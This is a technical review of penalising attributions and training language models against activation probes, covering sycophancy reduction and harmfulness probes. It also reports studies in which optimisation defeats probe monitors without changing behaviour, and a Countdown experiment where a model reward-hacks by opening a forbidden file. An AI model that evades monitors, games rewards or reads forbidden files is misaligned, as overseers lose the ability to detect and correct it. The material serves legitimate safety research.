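An attribution penalty trains a network to give low attributions to features that shouldn't influence its output. Someone first marks these features, and training then minimizes

task loss + λ · Σ (attribution of each marked feature)²

Many networks can fit the same labels, and the penalty favors those that do so without the marked features. Ross and colleagues give the example of a model for pneumonia patients that learned to associate asthma with a lower chance of returning to the hospital. This association held in the training data only because patients with asthma had received better care. A hospital that used the model to set priorities would have put these patients in danger.

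### Marking irrelevant inputs

The full loss of Ross and colleagues has three terms:

−Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ · ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log pₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

Here pₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k for example n, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Aₙᵢ is 1 if a person has marked input i as irrelevant in example n, and 0 otherwise. The first term is the usual classification loss, the second is the attribution penalty, and the third discourages large weights.

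The penalty only shrinks gradients. Rewarding large gradients for relevant inputs would require knowing how large they should be, and even a model that relies on the right inputs can have small gradients far from the decision boundary.

The main test was Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small gray square in one corner of each image. The shade of the square depends on the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A small network reached 96% accuracy on ordinary test digits but only 55% on the decoy version, despite 99.6% accuracy in training. When Ross and colleagues penalized the gradient inside the squares, test accuracy rose to the level for ordinary digits.

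A second test added four measurements of flowers to medical data about tumors, so that the flower measurements also revealed the diagnosis. Average accuracy was 92% with the flower measurements and 81% without them. After training with the penalty, accuracy was almost the same with or without them.

The penalty can work with few annotations. In a set of tiny colored images, either of two rules could determine the class, and networks consistently learned the one about the corner pixels. Penalizing reliance on the corners made them learn the other rule. This took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the data, but only 50 when every training batch included some annotated images.

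λ₁ is harder to choose than most training settings because validation data often contain the same misleading feature as the training data, so a network that exploits it will look best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the classification loss. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference to the network, but a much larger value reduced its accuracy to chance.

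These experiments include the most basic control, a test set in which the misleading feature no longer predicts the label. They are also unusually easy, because the researchers added the feature themselves and knew where it was. To handle cases where its location is unknown, they trained a series of networks, each penalized for relying on the inputs that had the largest gradients in the earlier ones. On Decoy MNIST, the second network recovered the normal accuracy without any annotations. But a later one sometimes used the squares again, so a person still has to choose between the networks.

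### Other attributions

An input gradient describes each input separately, but sometimes the problem is a combination of inputs. Rieger and colleagues addressed this with contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP) in *Interpretations are useful* (2019). Contextual decomposition splits every activation into a part β that comes from a chosen group of inputs and a remainder γ. At a ReLU, the two parts become

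β′ = ReLU(β),  γ′ = ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β)

For the network 2 · ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂) at the input (1, 1), the first input alone gets a score of 6, the second alone gets 0, and the two together get 2. Their interaction is the difference, 2 − (6 + 0) = −4. Penalizing the second input's own score would have no effect because it is already 0, but penalizing the interaction would weaken that input's influence.

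*Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) describes how the explanation error can compare the scores of features or interactions with any values that prior knowledge suggests, not just zero. *Interpretations are useful* reports better accuracy on toy and real data, but cautions that the benefit depends on the quality of the prior knowledge.

Expected gradients, which Gabriel Erion and colleagues introduced for the same purpose, are a variant of integrated gradients. With a black image as the baseline, integrated gradients always assign zero to black pixels, even when these matter. Expected gradients instead average over many baselines:

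φᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̄ + t(x − x̄))

Here x̄ is a random training example and t is a random number between 0 and 1. A single draw per training step gives a noisy estimate, but the noise averages out over many steps.

### Penalizing bad explanations

Other penalties train the network so that an existing explanation method describes it more accurately, without marking any feature as irrelevant. The linear-fit penalty of Plumb and colleagues is one version of their method, ExpO. Another version penalizes changes in the output between nearby inputs.

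Yoshikawa and Iwata use the insertion and deletion tests in their method, ID-ExpO. With p as the probability of the correct class and φ as the attributions, it minimizes

task loss − λ₁ · average log p(inserted) + λ₂ · average log [p(deleted) / p(original)] + λ₃ · ‖φ‖²

The second term rewards high confidence when only the most important pixels are visible, and the third rewards low confidence when they are missing. The last term keeps the attributions from growing without limit.

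One experiment used Grad-CAM to explain 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images before and after fine-tuning. Both scores improved for 57.8% of the images with ID-ExpO, compared with 34.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and about 40% with the two versions of ExpO. Accuracy could stay comparable to ordinary fine-tuning. The explanations also improved on a third test that the training did not target.

However, all three tests hide parts of the image, and ID-ExpO trains on such images, so the network may only have become better at classifying incomplete images. Yoshikawa and Iwata reply that networks not trained on images with hidden pixels have an unfair advantage on these tests. This is plausible for deletion, where a network that handles hidden pixels poorly scores well because its predicted probability drops quickly, but the same weakness should hurt its insertion score. Fine-tuning on randomly masked images,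 without any explanation in the loss, would separate the effect of masking from that of the explanation loss.

Even a real improvement wouldn't make the network rely on the right features. In the bird example, the network s = h uses only the background. A linear explanation describes this network perfectly, so a penalty on the explanation's error would be zero.

### When wrong explanations help just as much

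*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined methods for answering questions about photographs. The benchmark, VQA-CPv2, has different answer frequencies in training and testing, so a model that guesses from the question alone does badly. Two methods, HINT and SCR, train the model to have larger gradients for image regions that people consider relevant. HINT raised test accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2%, and SCR raised it to 49.1%, apparently because the models now relied on the right regions.

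Shrestha and colleagues then repeated the training with the wrong regions:

| Regions used as the target | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changing every epoch | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences were not statistically significant, and the versions of each method were right and wrong on mostly the same questions. The gain must therefore have another cause. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to about 75%, which suggests that the extra loss term made the models rely less on the training set's answer frequencies. This helps when the frequencies differ between training and test, but on VQAv2, where they stay the same, accuracy fell from 64.4% to 61.3%.

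To test this account, Shrestha and colleagues added a term that pushes the scores of all answers toward zero without using the image. Applying it to 1% of the training data gave 48.9%.

Correct targets had some effect on the explanations. With these targets, the most influential region was among the three most relevant for about 30% of correct answers under HINT and 20% under SCR, and both figures were lower with wrong targets. But most correct answers still depended mainly on other regions.

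An accuracy gain from an explanation penalty is therefore weak evidence unless the gain disappears when the same training uses wrong targets. Ross and colleagues have partial evidence of this kind from their colored images. Penalizing everything except the corners let the network reach 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples instead of almost 10,000, while penalizing the corners slowed learning until there were enough examples.

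### Better maps without better generalization

Even with correct targets, a better explanation may not mean a better model. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, used medical images in which a disease was correlated with the hospital or the angle of the X-ray, and this correlation changed between training and testing. They had masks showing the relevant anatomy and compared several ways of training networks to ignore the rest of the image. Some methods penalized gradients outside the mask, and others made the activations similar for an image and a copy with its background pixels shuffled.

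These methods improved generalization and changed the heat maps, but networks whose maps agreed more closely with the masks did not reliably generalize better.

Experiments on a synthetic data set show that a network can generalize well even when its heat maps highlight a misleading feature. The task was to tell one cross from two. The position of a small box indicated the class in the training images but was misleading in new ones. An ordinary network had an AUROC of 0 on the new images, meaning that it ranked every pair of images from different classes the wrong way round (0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking). As a control, Viviano and colleagues trained another network only on images in which everything outside the crosses was shuffled. This network never saw the box during training, so it could not have learned the shortcut, and it generalized well. Its heat maps still highlighted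 the box, so someone judging it by those maps would have rejected a working network.

On this synthetic data, agreement with the masks correlated with accuracy across the trained networks. The correlation did not hold on the medical images, possibly because their misleading features have no definite location. For example, if one hospital's X-ray machine produces higher contrast, the difference is visible even inside the lungs, so no mask can exclude it. A study of attribution penalties should therefore measure generalization directly and compare the penalty with hiding the irrelevant pixels during training.

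### Changing the irrelevant inputs instead

Another problem is that a gradient describes only small changes. In the bird example, where the background h is 1 for water and −1 for land, suppose the score is

s = (3h − h³) / 2

The score is 1 over water and −1 over land, so it depends entirely on the background. But its derivative, (3 − 3h²)/2, is zero on both backgrounds, so the gradient penalty is zero for every training picture. The network still misclassifies every waterbird over land.

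Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, prove a related result for a class of statistical models called Gaussian processes. Zero gradients at the training examples make the model insensitive to an irrelevant feature only if the model is very smooth. Enforcing that much smoothness can also weaken its use of relevant features. They propose changing the marked pixels during training and requiring the correct answer anyway:

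loss(x) + α · max over ε of loss(x + ε·m)

The mask m is 1 for marked pixels and 0 elsewhere, and each entry of ε can be at most κ in size. A gradient search looks for the most harmful change. The size of the change matters because changing h from 1 to 0.9 only lowers the score above to 0.986, while changing it to −1 reverses the answer.

The following results are accuracies for the worst group in each data set, averaged over three runs:

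| Training | Decoy MNIST | Plant disease | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Perturbations | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Both | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

Heo and colleagues' Decoy MNIST is harder than the original because the decoy fills half of the image and changes sides. CDEP did no better on it than ordinary training, but they attribute this to differences from the original setup.

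Perturbations work less well when many inputs are irrelevant. Heo and colleagues consider a linear model with D irrelevant inputs that all equal the correct answer and one relevant input that equals the answer plus noise with variance 1/K. Training adds random noise to each irrelevant input. The relevant input gets a weight of K/(K + D), which for K = 10 is 0.5 with 10 irrelevant inputs but 0.1 with 90. The added noise averages out over many inputs, so the model can still get the answer from them. In the decoy images, every pixel in half of the picture reveals the digit, which helps explain why neither method was enough alone.

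The plant test replaced the background with a uniform color. Perturbation training makes similar changes to images, so photographs taken outside the laboratory would be a fairer test. In the skin cancer data, colored patches appear only in images of harmless lesions. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but it lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 63.2%. With both methods combined, accuracy was 69.6% on harmless lesions without a patch and 70.4% on cancers. In each case the network relied less on the patch but missed more cancers, so such studies should report results for each group separately.

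### Penalizing a concept inside the network

Marking pixels works only for features with a known location. Fel and colleagues instead penalize the attribution assigned to a concept direction in the activations. They work mainly at Goodfire, which develops interpretability technology for sale and so has a commercial interest in showing that such training works.

Their main vision experiment used DINOv2, an image model trained on unlabeled pictures, and the 2,066 birds whose class and background matched perfectly. To estimate the background direction, they placed each of 64 other birds on both backgrounds and averaged the difference in activations, without using the birds' classes. They recomputed the direction every 100 training steps because a network can otherwise move the concept to a new direction.

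With all of DINOv2 trainable and the penalty at the last layer, worst-group accuracy rose from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the attribution formula. A penalty at a middle layer gave 85.9% to 93.8%. Feature visualizations of the two classes showed branches and water after ordinary training, and birds after training with a penalty.

The paired pictures contain information that the training labels lack, so the comparison with 51.6% doesn't show that attribution penalties are the best way to use it. When DINOv2 was frozen, methods that delete the background direction from the activations did about as well. But accuracy fell as Fel and colleagues rotated the penalized direction away from the correct one, so the gain did depend on the right target, unlike in the experiments by Shrestha and colleagues.

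A direction that is good for detecting a concept can be the wrong one to penalize. Suppose a layer has the activations z₁ = b + h and z₂ = b, where b represents the bird and h the background. Changing the background moves the activations along (1, 0), but the best probe for the background computes z₁ − z₂, so its direction is (1, −1). For the score u₁z₁ + u₂z₂, a gradient penalty along (1, 0) sets u₁ to zero and leaves only the bird. A penalty along the probe's direction makes u₁ and u₂ equal, so the score is u₁(2b + h), which still uses the background. In one comparison on the frozen network, penalizing the difference between averages gave about 90% accuracy in the worst group, compared with about 80% for the direction of a trained probe.

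The penalty can also apply only in certain contexts. For pictures of golf balls, Fel and colleagues specified that the classifier should rely on the tee if there is one and otherwise on the ball. They took the contexts and the penalized concepts from a sparse autoencoder. To check the result without gradients, they covered parts of the pictures. When a tee was present, covering it lowered the class score by about 27%, compared with 7% for covering the ball. For a classifier trained to rely on the ball, covering the ball lowered the score by about 50%, and covering the tee had no effect.

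### Ignoring a concept or erasing it

A concept stops influencing the output if the earlier layers stop encoding it or the later layers stop using it. Which one happens depends partly on the attribution formula.

Let g = c·∇f(z) be the later layers' sensitivity to the concept direction c, and let a = c·z be the position of the activations along it. The gradient penalty is g², which is zero only if the later layers are insensitive to the concept. The penalty for gradient × input is (g·a)², which the earlier layers can also reduce to zero by making a zero, since they control a directly.

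Suppose the earlier layers encode the background as a = e·h, where h is 1 or −1, and the output has gradient g with respect to a. The penalty for gradient × input is then g²e². At g = 2 and e = 0.5, its derivative is 2ge² = 1 with respect to g and 2g²e = 4 with respect to e. If training follows only this penalty in small steps, e falls to zero while g falls only to about 1.94. This removes the background from the activations, but the later layers would still react if it came back. The gradient penalty, g², has derivatives of 4 for g and 0 for e, so it lowers g to zero and leaves the background in the activations.

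A stop-gradient on the activation factor a makes the derivative with respect to e zero, so training can lower the penalty only by lowering g. The penalty's value doesn't change, but the network now has to stop using the concept rather than erase it.

Fel and colleagues also tried intermediate cases by multiplying the gradient through a by a number ρ between 0 and 1. In the example, the outcome switches at ρ = e²/g² = 1/16, with g reaching zero first below this value and e above it. DINOv2 also switched abruptly, at smaller values of ρ when the penalty was stronger. The example doesn't reproduce this dependence on the penalty's strength because it leaves out the task loss.

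The trained networks broadly match this account. When the gradient penalty was applied at the last layer, the original probe still detected the background with an AUROC near 1. With gradient × input, the probe's AUROC fell toward chance, and a new nonlinear probe also failed to detect the background. The average activations for land and water had merged within each class of bird. Penalties based on integrated gradients or on deleting the concept coordinate can also be lowered by erasing the concept, since their formulas contain a too. This makes erasure possible but doesn't guarantee it. At the middle layer, the original probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 with every penalty, including gradient × input.

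Neither outcome is always better. Erasing a concept at the last layer ensures that the final decision can't use it, but a model needs the concept of harm to refuse harmful requests.

### Chest X-rays

Fel and colleagues also tried to find misleading features automatically. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. The team trained a linear classifier on top of a frozen image model, RAD-DINO, using 1,152 X-rays from the CheXpert data set. Half showed both a collapsed lung and a drain, and half showed neither.

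The researchers took candidate features from a sparse autoencoder. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, looked at example images for 120 of these features and rated how misleading each feature was. One version of the instructions mentioned chest drains, and the other referred only to features that aren't evidence of the disease. The researchers used the selected features to choose contrasting images and penalized up to eight directions along which those images differed.

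Accuracy in the worst group was 33.3% after ordinary training. Training on data with all four combinations in equal numbers raised it to 56.0%, which is still close to guessing. Some penalties based on the language model's choices matched or exceeded 56.0%. However, each group in the test set had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points, and the standard error is about ten points. The results support the claim that these penalties improve on ordinary training, but not that they improve on balanced data.

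The procedure also relied indirectly on drain labels. The language model never saw them, but the researchers used them to select equal numbers of images with and without drains, 600 in total, for estimating the directions. A stricter test would start from images in which the drain and the disease always occur together.

### Sycophancy

The last experiment concerns sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. OLMo 3 7B became more sycophantic during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one of two responses. A language model classified fewer than 1% of the training pairs as containing sycophancy. The preferred responses came from a large model and the rejected ones from a small model that was much less sycophantic, so the increase may have come from the overall difference between the two models.

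Fel and colleagues measured sycophancy by asking a factual question, telling the model that its answer was wrong, and recording how often it changed its answer. They estimated a direction from conversations in which the model had given in or held firm before DPO. During DPO, they penalized this direction's influence on the preference margin, the amount by which the model favors the preferred response.

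With gradient × input, sycophancy stayed near its level before DPO, while average performance on six benchmarks rose about as much as with ordinary DPO. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. One control was DPO with a lower learning rate, which reduces sycophancy because the model learns less of everything. Filtering the data and lowering the reward for sycophantic responses gave about the same trade-off between sycophancy and benchmark performance as this control, but gradient × input did clearly better.

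Penalties based on random noise or on swapping the concept between examples failed, even though the formulas are equivalent for linear models. The sycophancy measure counts every change of answer, so a model that had learned to keep its answer even when it was wrong would score well. Challenges in which the user is right would test for this.

To find where the penalty had changed the model, Fel and colleagues copied layers from the penalized model into one trained with ordinary DPO. Copying five consecutive layers, ending at or just after the penalized layer, reproduced up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy. Copying single layers from after the penalized one had no effect. The penalty therefore mostly changed what the earlier layers passed on, rather than how the later layers used it. A new linear probe could still tell sycophantic replies from firm ones without error, so the penalty had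 not erased the concept from the model.

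## Training a model through a reading of its activations

An attribution penalty, like the one against sycophancy, lowers a concept's influence on the output. Sometimes developers want to penalize the concept itself, for example when a model writes harmful instructions or makes false claims. A probe can often detect such content in the activations, using far less computation than having a large model check every answer. Training can then lower the probe's score, but the score can fall either because the behavior has changed or because the probe no longer detects it.

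### Two ways to lower a score

Suppose a model with weights θ writes the text y with probability π(y, θ), and a probe computes the score q(y, θ) from the activations behind that text. The expected score is

S(θ) = Σ π(y, θ) · q(y, θ), summed over all texts y

By the product rule, its gradient has two terms:

∇S = average of [q(y, θ) · ∇log π(y, θ)] + average of ∇q(y, θ)

Both averages are over texts that the model samples. Descending along the first term makes low-scoring texts more likely. The second term is the direct gradient, which acts on the model's activations for each text.

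For example, a model might answer a dangerous question harmfully half of the time. The probe gives the harmful answer a score of 2 and the harmless one −1, where a positive score means "harmful". Training can adjust a, which sets the probability of the harmful answer, p = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), and c, which is added to both scores. At a = c = 0, the expected score is 0.5. Its derivative with respect to a is 3p(1 − p) = 0.75, which comes from the first term, and its derivative with respect to c is 1, which comes from the direct gradient.

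Lowering a makes harmful answers rarer. Lowering c to −3 gives scores of −1 and −4, so the probe classifies both answers as harmless, but the model still answers harmfully half the time. The derivative with respect to a also shrinks as harmful answers become rare, while the derivative with respect to c stays at 1.

Detaching the score with a stop-gradient removes the direct gradient, so c no longer receives a training signal. However, the activations still come from the model being trained, so every update can change them as a side effect, and the same text may get a different score later.

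To keep each text's score constant, the probe has to read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as the copy processes the text. The trained weights then don't affect q, so training can lower the expected score only by changing the text. This requires a second model in memory and an extra forward pass. If only the probe's weights are frozen, it still reads the activations of the model in training, so the direct gradient can still change its scores.

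### Frozen and updated probes

Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, used probes as the only signal for making models less harmful or more honest. They minimized

average over tokens of Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ) + β · KL

Here zₖ is the score of probe k at a token. The first term is a hinge loss, which is zero once every score is −1 or lower. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's on answers to ordinary instructions. This term is meant to preserve the model's general abilities. The hinge loss acts through the direct gradient, but it can still change what the model writes, because later layers compute the next token from the activations.

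The harmfulness experiments used Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which the researchers had removed the direction responsible for refusals. Both models complied with most harmful requests. The researchers fitted the probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. Each of the 50 training steps sampled new answers to 16 prompts. Some runs used a single linear probe. Others used 16 probes on learned nonlinear features, and all 16 probes had to classify a token as harmless.

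The researchers either froze the probes or updated them after every step, using the same labeled answers but activations from the current model. For comparison, they also trained models with DPO on 750 pairs of answers. They then tested each model on 40 new harmful requests, both directly and with a forced opening that made the answer begin as if the model had agreed to help. A language model graded the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful):

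| Training | Mistral | Llama | Mistral, forced opening | Llama, forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| DPO | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Updated set of 16 probes | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero although the models remained harmful. The scores of harmful and harmless answers had dropped together until both were below the threshold, like the shift c in the example. An updated probe would move its threshold to −2.5, halfway between the new scores, and the harmful answer would again score above it. Shifting both kinds of answers equally therefore can't keep harmful answers below the threshold if the probe is repeatedly updated. During training, the directions of the updated linear probes rotated by up to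 about 90 degrees. Fitting new probes from scratch after every step gave broadly similar results, so the important thing is to keep the probe current as the model changes.

The low scores in the table come from checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original performance on three benchmarks of general ability. The models also answered at least 94% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

### Bomb recipes

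At the selected checkpoints, the models trained with updated probes explicitly refused in at most 1% of their responses to harmful requests. Instead, they often interpreted a harmful request as a harmless one. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, Llama explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally flavorful dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers looked like compliance but contained nothing usable, such as a hacking program with a comment where the code should be. A large share of the answers, especially from Mistral, were broken text.

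This follows from the objective, which penalizes activations that resemble those of harmful answers but doesn't specify a good response. A recipe or gibberish satisfies it as well as a refusal does. The harmfulness scores in the table therefore overstate how much the models improved for a user who needs a clear answer.

The change was also easy to undo. Libon and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model from the last row of the table on 400 harmless conversations, and its harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The same fine-tuning raised the harmfulness of the original Llama, with its refusals intact, only from 0.11 to 0.12. Removing the refusal direction changed the scores of models trained with updated probes by at most 0.07, but raised the original Llama's from 0.09 to 0.76. The new behavior doesn't depend on the usual refusal mechanism, but it may depend on a small change to the weights that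 further training overwrites.

The honesty experiment used Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before answering, and probes fitted on examples in which a model had been told to deceive. The MASK test first establishes what the model believes, then checks whether it contradicts that belief under pressure. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with an updated linear probe, 70% with 16 nonlinear probes and 75% with a set of linear ones. For example, the original model wrote an article claiming that scientists had invented *Tyrannosaurus rex*, while a trained one objected that the fossils were real. Libon and colleagues found no broken text or changes of topic in this experiment. But they chose the best checkpoint on the same 100 questions they used to report results, so the gains are probably somewhat too high.

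### The score as a reward

Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment with the same models, training data and KL penalty, but used the score as a reward signal. They estimated a harmfulness direction as the difference between the average activations for harmful and safe answers. They ran each new answer through a frozen copy of the original model to score it, then used the score-function estimator to make low-scoring answers more likely. Each token's penalty also included the scores of later tokens, weighted less the further away they were, because an early word can commit the model to a harmful answer.

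On a standard set of harmful requests, this lowered harmfulness from about 0.7 to 0.01 for both models. Libon and colleagues' method reached 0.16 for Mistral and 0.19 for Llama under the same selection rule. The two methods differ in how they read harmfulness as well as in the direct gradient. When Fel and colleagues used other probes as rewards on the same frozen copy, Llama's harmfulness ended between 0.05 and 0.27.

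Training with the reward also caused more refusals of safe prompts, 14% to 20% compared with 2% to 10% for the direct gradient. For Mistral, the difference was larger on safe prompts that were not used to choose the checkpoint. Mistral answered 67% of these after training with the reward, compared with 91% both before training and after training with the direct gradient.

Fel and colleagues then applied the original probe to activations from the trained models on 1,000 harmful and safe answers. Without a harm penalty, the probe's AUROC was 0.87. After 50 updates with the direct gradient, it fell to between 0.58 and 0.64, whether or not they had updated the probe used for training. With the score as a reward, it stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. The difference remained when both methods used the same kind of probe, so the choice of probe doesn't explain it.

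Fel and colleagues also isolated the effect of the direct gradient. They started with a loss that a frozen copy computed from the model's output probabilities, then added the hinge loss on the model's own activations. The original probe's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.67 for Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 for Llama. All the harmfulness results come from a single random seed per setting, but the drop appeared in both models and across a wide range of penalty strengths.

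Both methods failed in longer runs. After 400 updates with the direct gradient, the original probe's AUROC for Mistral was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. The activations also grew, and because the loss excluded tokens with unusually large activations, some tokens were no longer penalized. The text eventually became incoherent.

With the reward, the original probe still had an AUROC of about 0.85 after 400 updates for Mistral and 1,000 for Llama, and harmfulness stayed at 0.01. But the answers to harmful requests became long moralizing passages or strings of refusals, and Mistral answered only 40% of safe prompts and Llama 58%. The frozen copy protected the probe, but the optimization still exploited the score through the text.

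### Which probe still works

Libon and colleagues concluded that training against probes need not reduce monitorability, while Fel and colleagues found that the direct gradient ruined the monitor. The two results are compatible because they concern different probes.

Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes to the trained models. For harmfulness, these had an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. For dishonesty, they had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before. Fel and colleagues got a similar result for harmfulness after training with the direct gradient, where refitted probes reached 0.84 to 0.86. Fel and colleagues also tested the original probe, which had become little better than chance. Someone who kept using it after training would therefore miss much of the harmful content that a new probe could still detect.

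This drop in AUROC to 0.6 means that training has also changed the order of the scores, since shifting every score equally would leave the AUROC unchanged. In the example, shifting both scores by −3 makes the original threshold useless, but the harmful answer still scores higher than the harmless one, so the AUROC remains perfect.

A probe refitted after training can detect harmfulness well even if the model's behavior has not improved. The models that Libon and colleagues trained with a frozen linear probe remained harmful, yet new probes detected harmfulness in them with an AUROC of 0.88 for Mistral and 0.90 for Llama. These scores show only that a linear probe can still read information about harmfulness from the activations.

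### A forbidden file

The second language experiment by Fel and colleagues tested whether a probe can prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the developers didn't intend. Qwen3.5-9B played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The prompt gave only an interval containing the target. The exact number was in a file named target.txt, which the model was told not to read. A correct answer on the nth attempt earned 0.8 + 0.2/n, which is 1 on the first attempt and 0.9 on the second. The model could also earn the full reward without reading the file, by learning that the target was always the lowest number in the interval.

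Training used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same problem. With the ordinary reward, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. Fel and colleagues then subtracted a penalty based on each attempt's highest score along a direction for forbidden actions. The model almost stopped opening the file within about ten updates, and honest solutions reached 96% to 98% by the end of training. Penalizing a random direction had no such effect. Discarding every attempt that opened the file worked in only one of three runs.

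The penalty worked with the direct gradient, without it, and with a separate frozen model as the reader. Before training, the original probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on forbidden and permitted actions, was 0.98. After 150 updates, it fell to 0.57 with the direct gradient, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing, and to between 0.87 and 0.90 without it. A refitted probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case. These results are averages over three seeds, so they are more reliable than the harmfulness results.

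Unlike AUROC, balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, so part of the drop to 0.57 may come from a shift in the scores. Scores can shift even when the training signal doesn't include a probe. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained models with rewards for answers that a program could check, then applied a probe from before training. The probe gives a positive score when it detects that a problem's answer can be derived. In ten runs, the average score for problems without a derivable answer ended between +2 and +13, on the wrong side of the threshold. The average for problems with one was higher, between +22 and +27, so the AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99. A new threshold would have been enough to make the probe useful again.

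The effect of the Countdown penalty carried over to a chess task in which the prompt forbids opening a file that contains the best move. The original model opened the file in 30% of episodes and solved 26% of the puzzles honestly. After ordinary Countdown training, it opened the file in 99% of episodes. The models trained with a probe penalty opened it in at most 0.4% and solved 48% to 71% of the puzzles honestly, with the best result for the separate frozen reader. However, the chess task closely resembles Countdown, since both place the answer in a forbidden file.

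### Rewards for correcting mistakes

Training with a frozen reader can also address behavior that is expensive to check. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used this method to reduce hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, checked the claims in answers by Gemma-3-12B-IT. The researchers then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's judgments.

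One probe locates factual claims as the model writes, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model can keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and these scores serve as rewards. During training, the reward probes read activations only from a frozen copy of the original model. The original model also judges whether the text is readable and relevant, and the reward depends on this judgment too. This makes it harder for training to produce strange text that scores well.

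After 360 steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of these 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims unaided, and 13 came from fixing individual claims through retractions and corrections. The other 35 came from inserting the retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Inserting the untrained model's own corrections already gives 24.9 points of this last kind of improvement, according to *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's announcement of the work. Much of the total is therefore due to the probes and how the system uses them, and only a small part to a change in what the model writes unaided.

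That smaller change doesn't seem to come from excessive caution, since the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer and the original made 63.6. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports a low cost, about $2.43 to label the data for a reward probe that grades answers against written criteria.

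The reward probes remained useful after training. Prasad and colleagues had the model write 32 corrections for a claim and used the probes to select the best one. The success rate was nearly the same whether the probes were applied to the trained model or the original. The test used only one seed. It shows that the probes still ranked corrections well, but not that their scores kept the same meaning.

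Goodfire concludes that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The experiment doesn't support this general comparison, because the frozen copy left no gradient that could change the representations to get a better score from the probe. Experiments by Fel and colleagues suggest that representations change readily when such a gradient exists. Prasad and colleagues more cautiously note that further optimization could still lead the model to evade the probes.

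### Probes that only choose the training data

A probe can also influence training by selecting which responses a model should learn to prefer, without providing a loss or a reward. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared this approach with training on a direct gradient from the probe. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, respond to toxic online comments.

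In the first approach, the original model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments. The researchers used the probe to choose the least toxic response as preferred and the most toxic as rejected, then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. A second version used an ordinary text classifier to choose the pairs. In the other approach, the researchers trained the model to imitate toxic comments, which simulates training on unfiltered internet data. They added the probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss, so the gradient flowed through the probe, unlike in the first approach.

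The table shows the share of responses to 100 test comments that were toxic, and the AUROC of three kinds of probes. The unused probe was made before training but not used in it.

| Training | Toxic responses | Probe used in training | Unused probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
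| Imitation, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Imitation, one-probe penalty | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |

Before training, 22% to 23% of the responses were toxic. DPO with probes reduced this share and left the probes accurate, as expected when the probe reads only the original model. The direct gradient lowered the original probe's AUROC much less than in Fel and colleagues' experiments, but it also barely changed the model's behavior. The difference between 38% and 35% is three responses, which could easily be chance.

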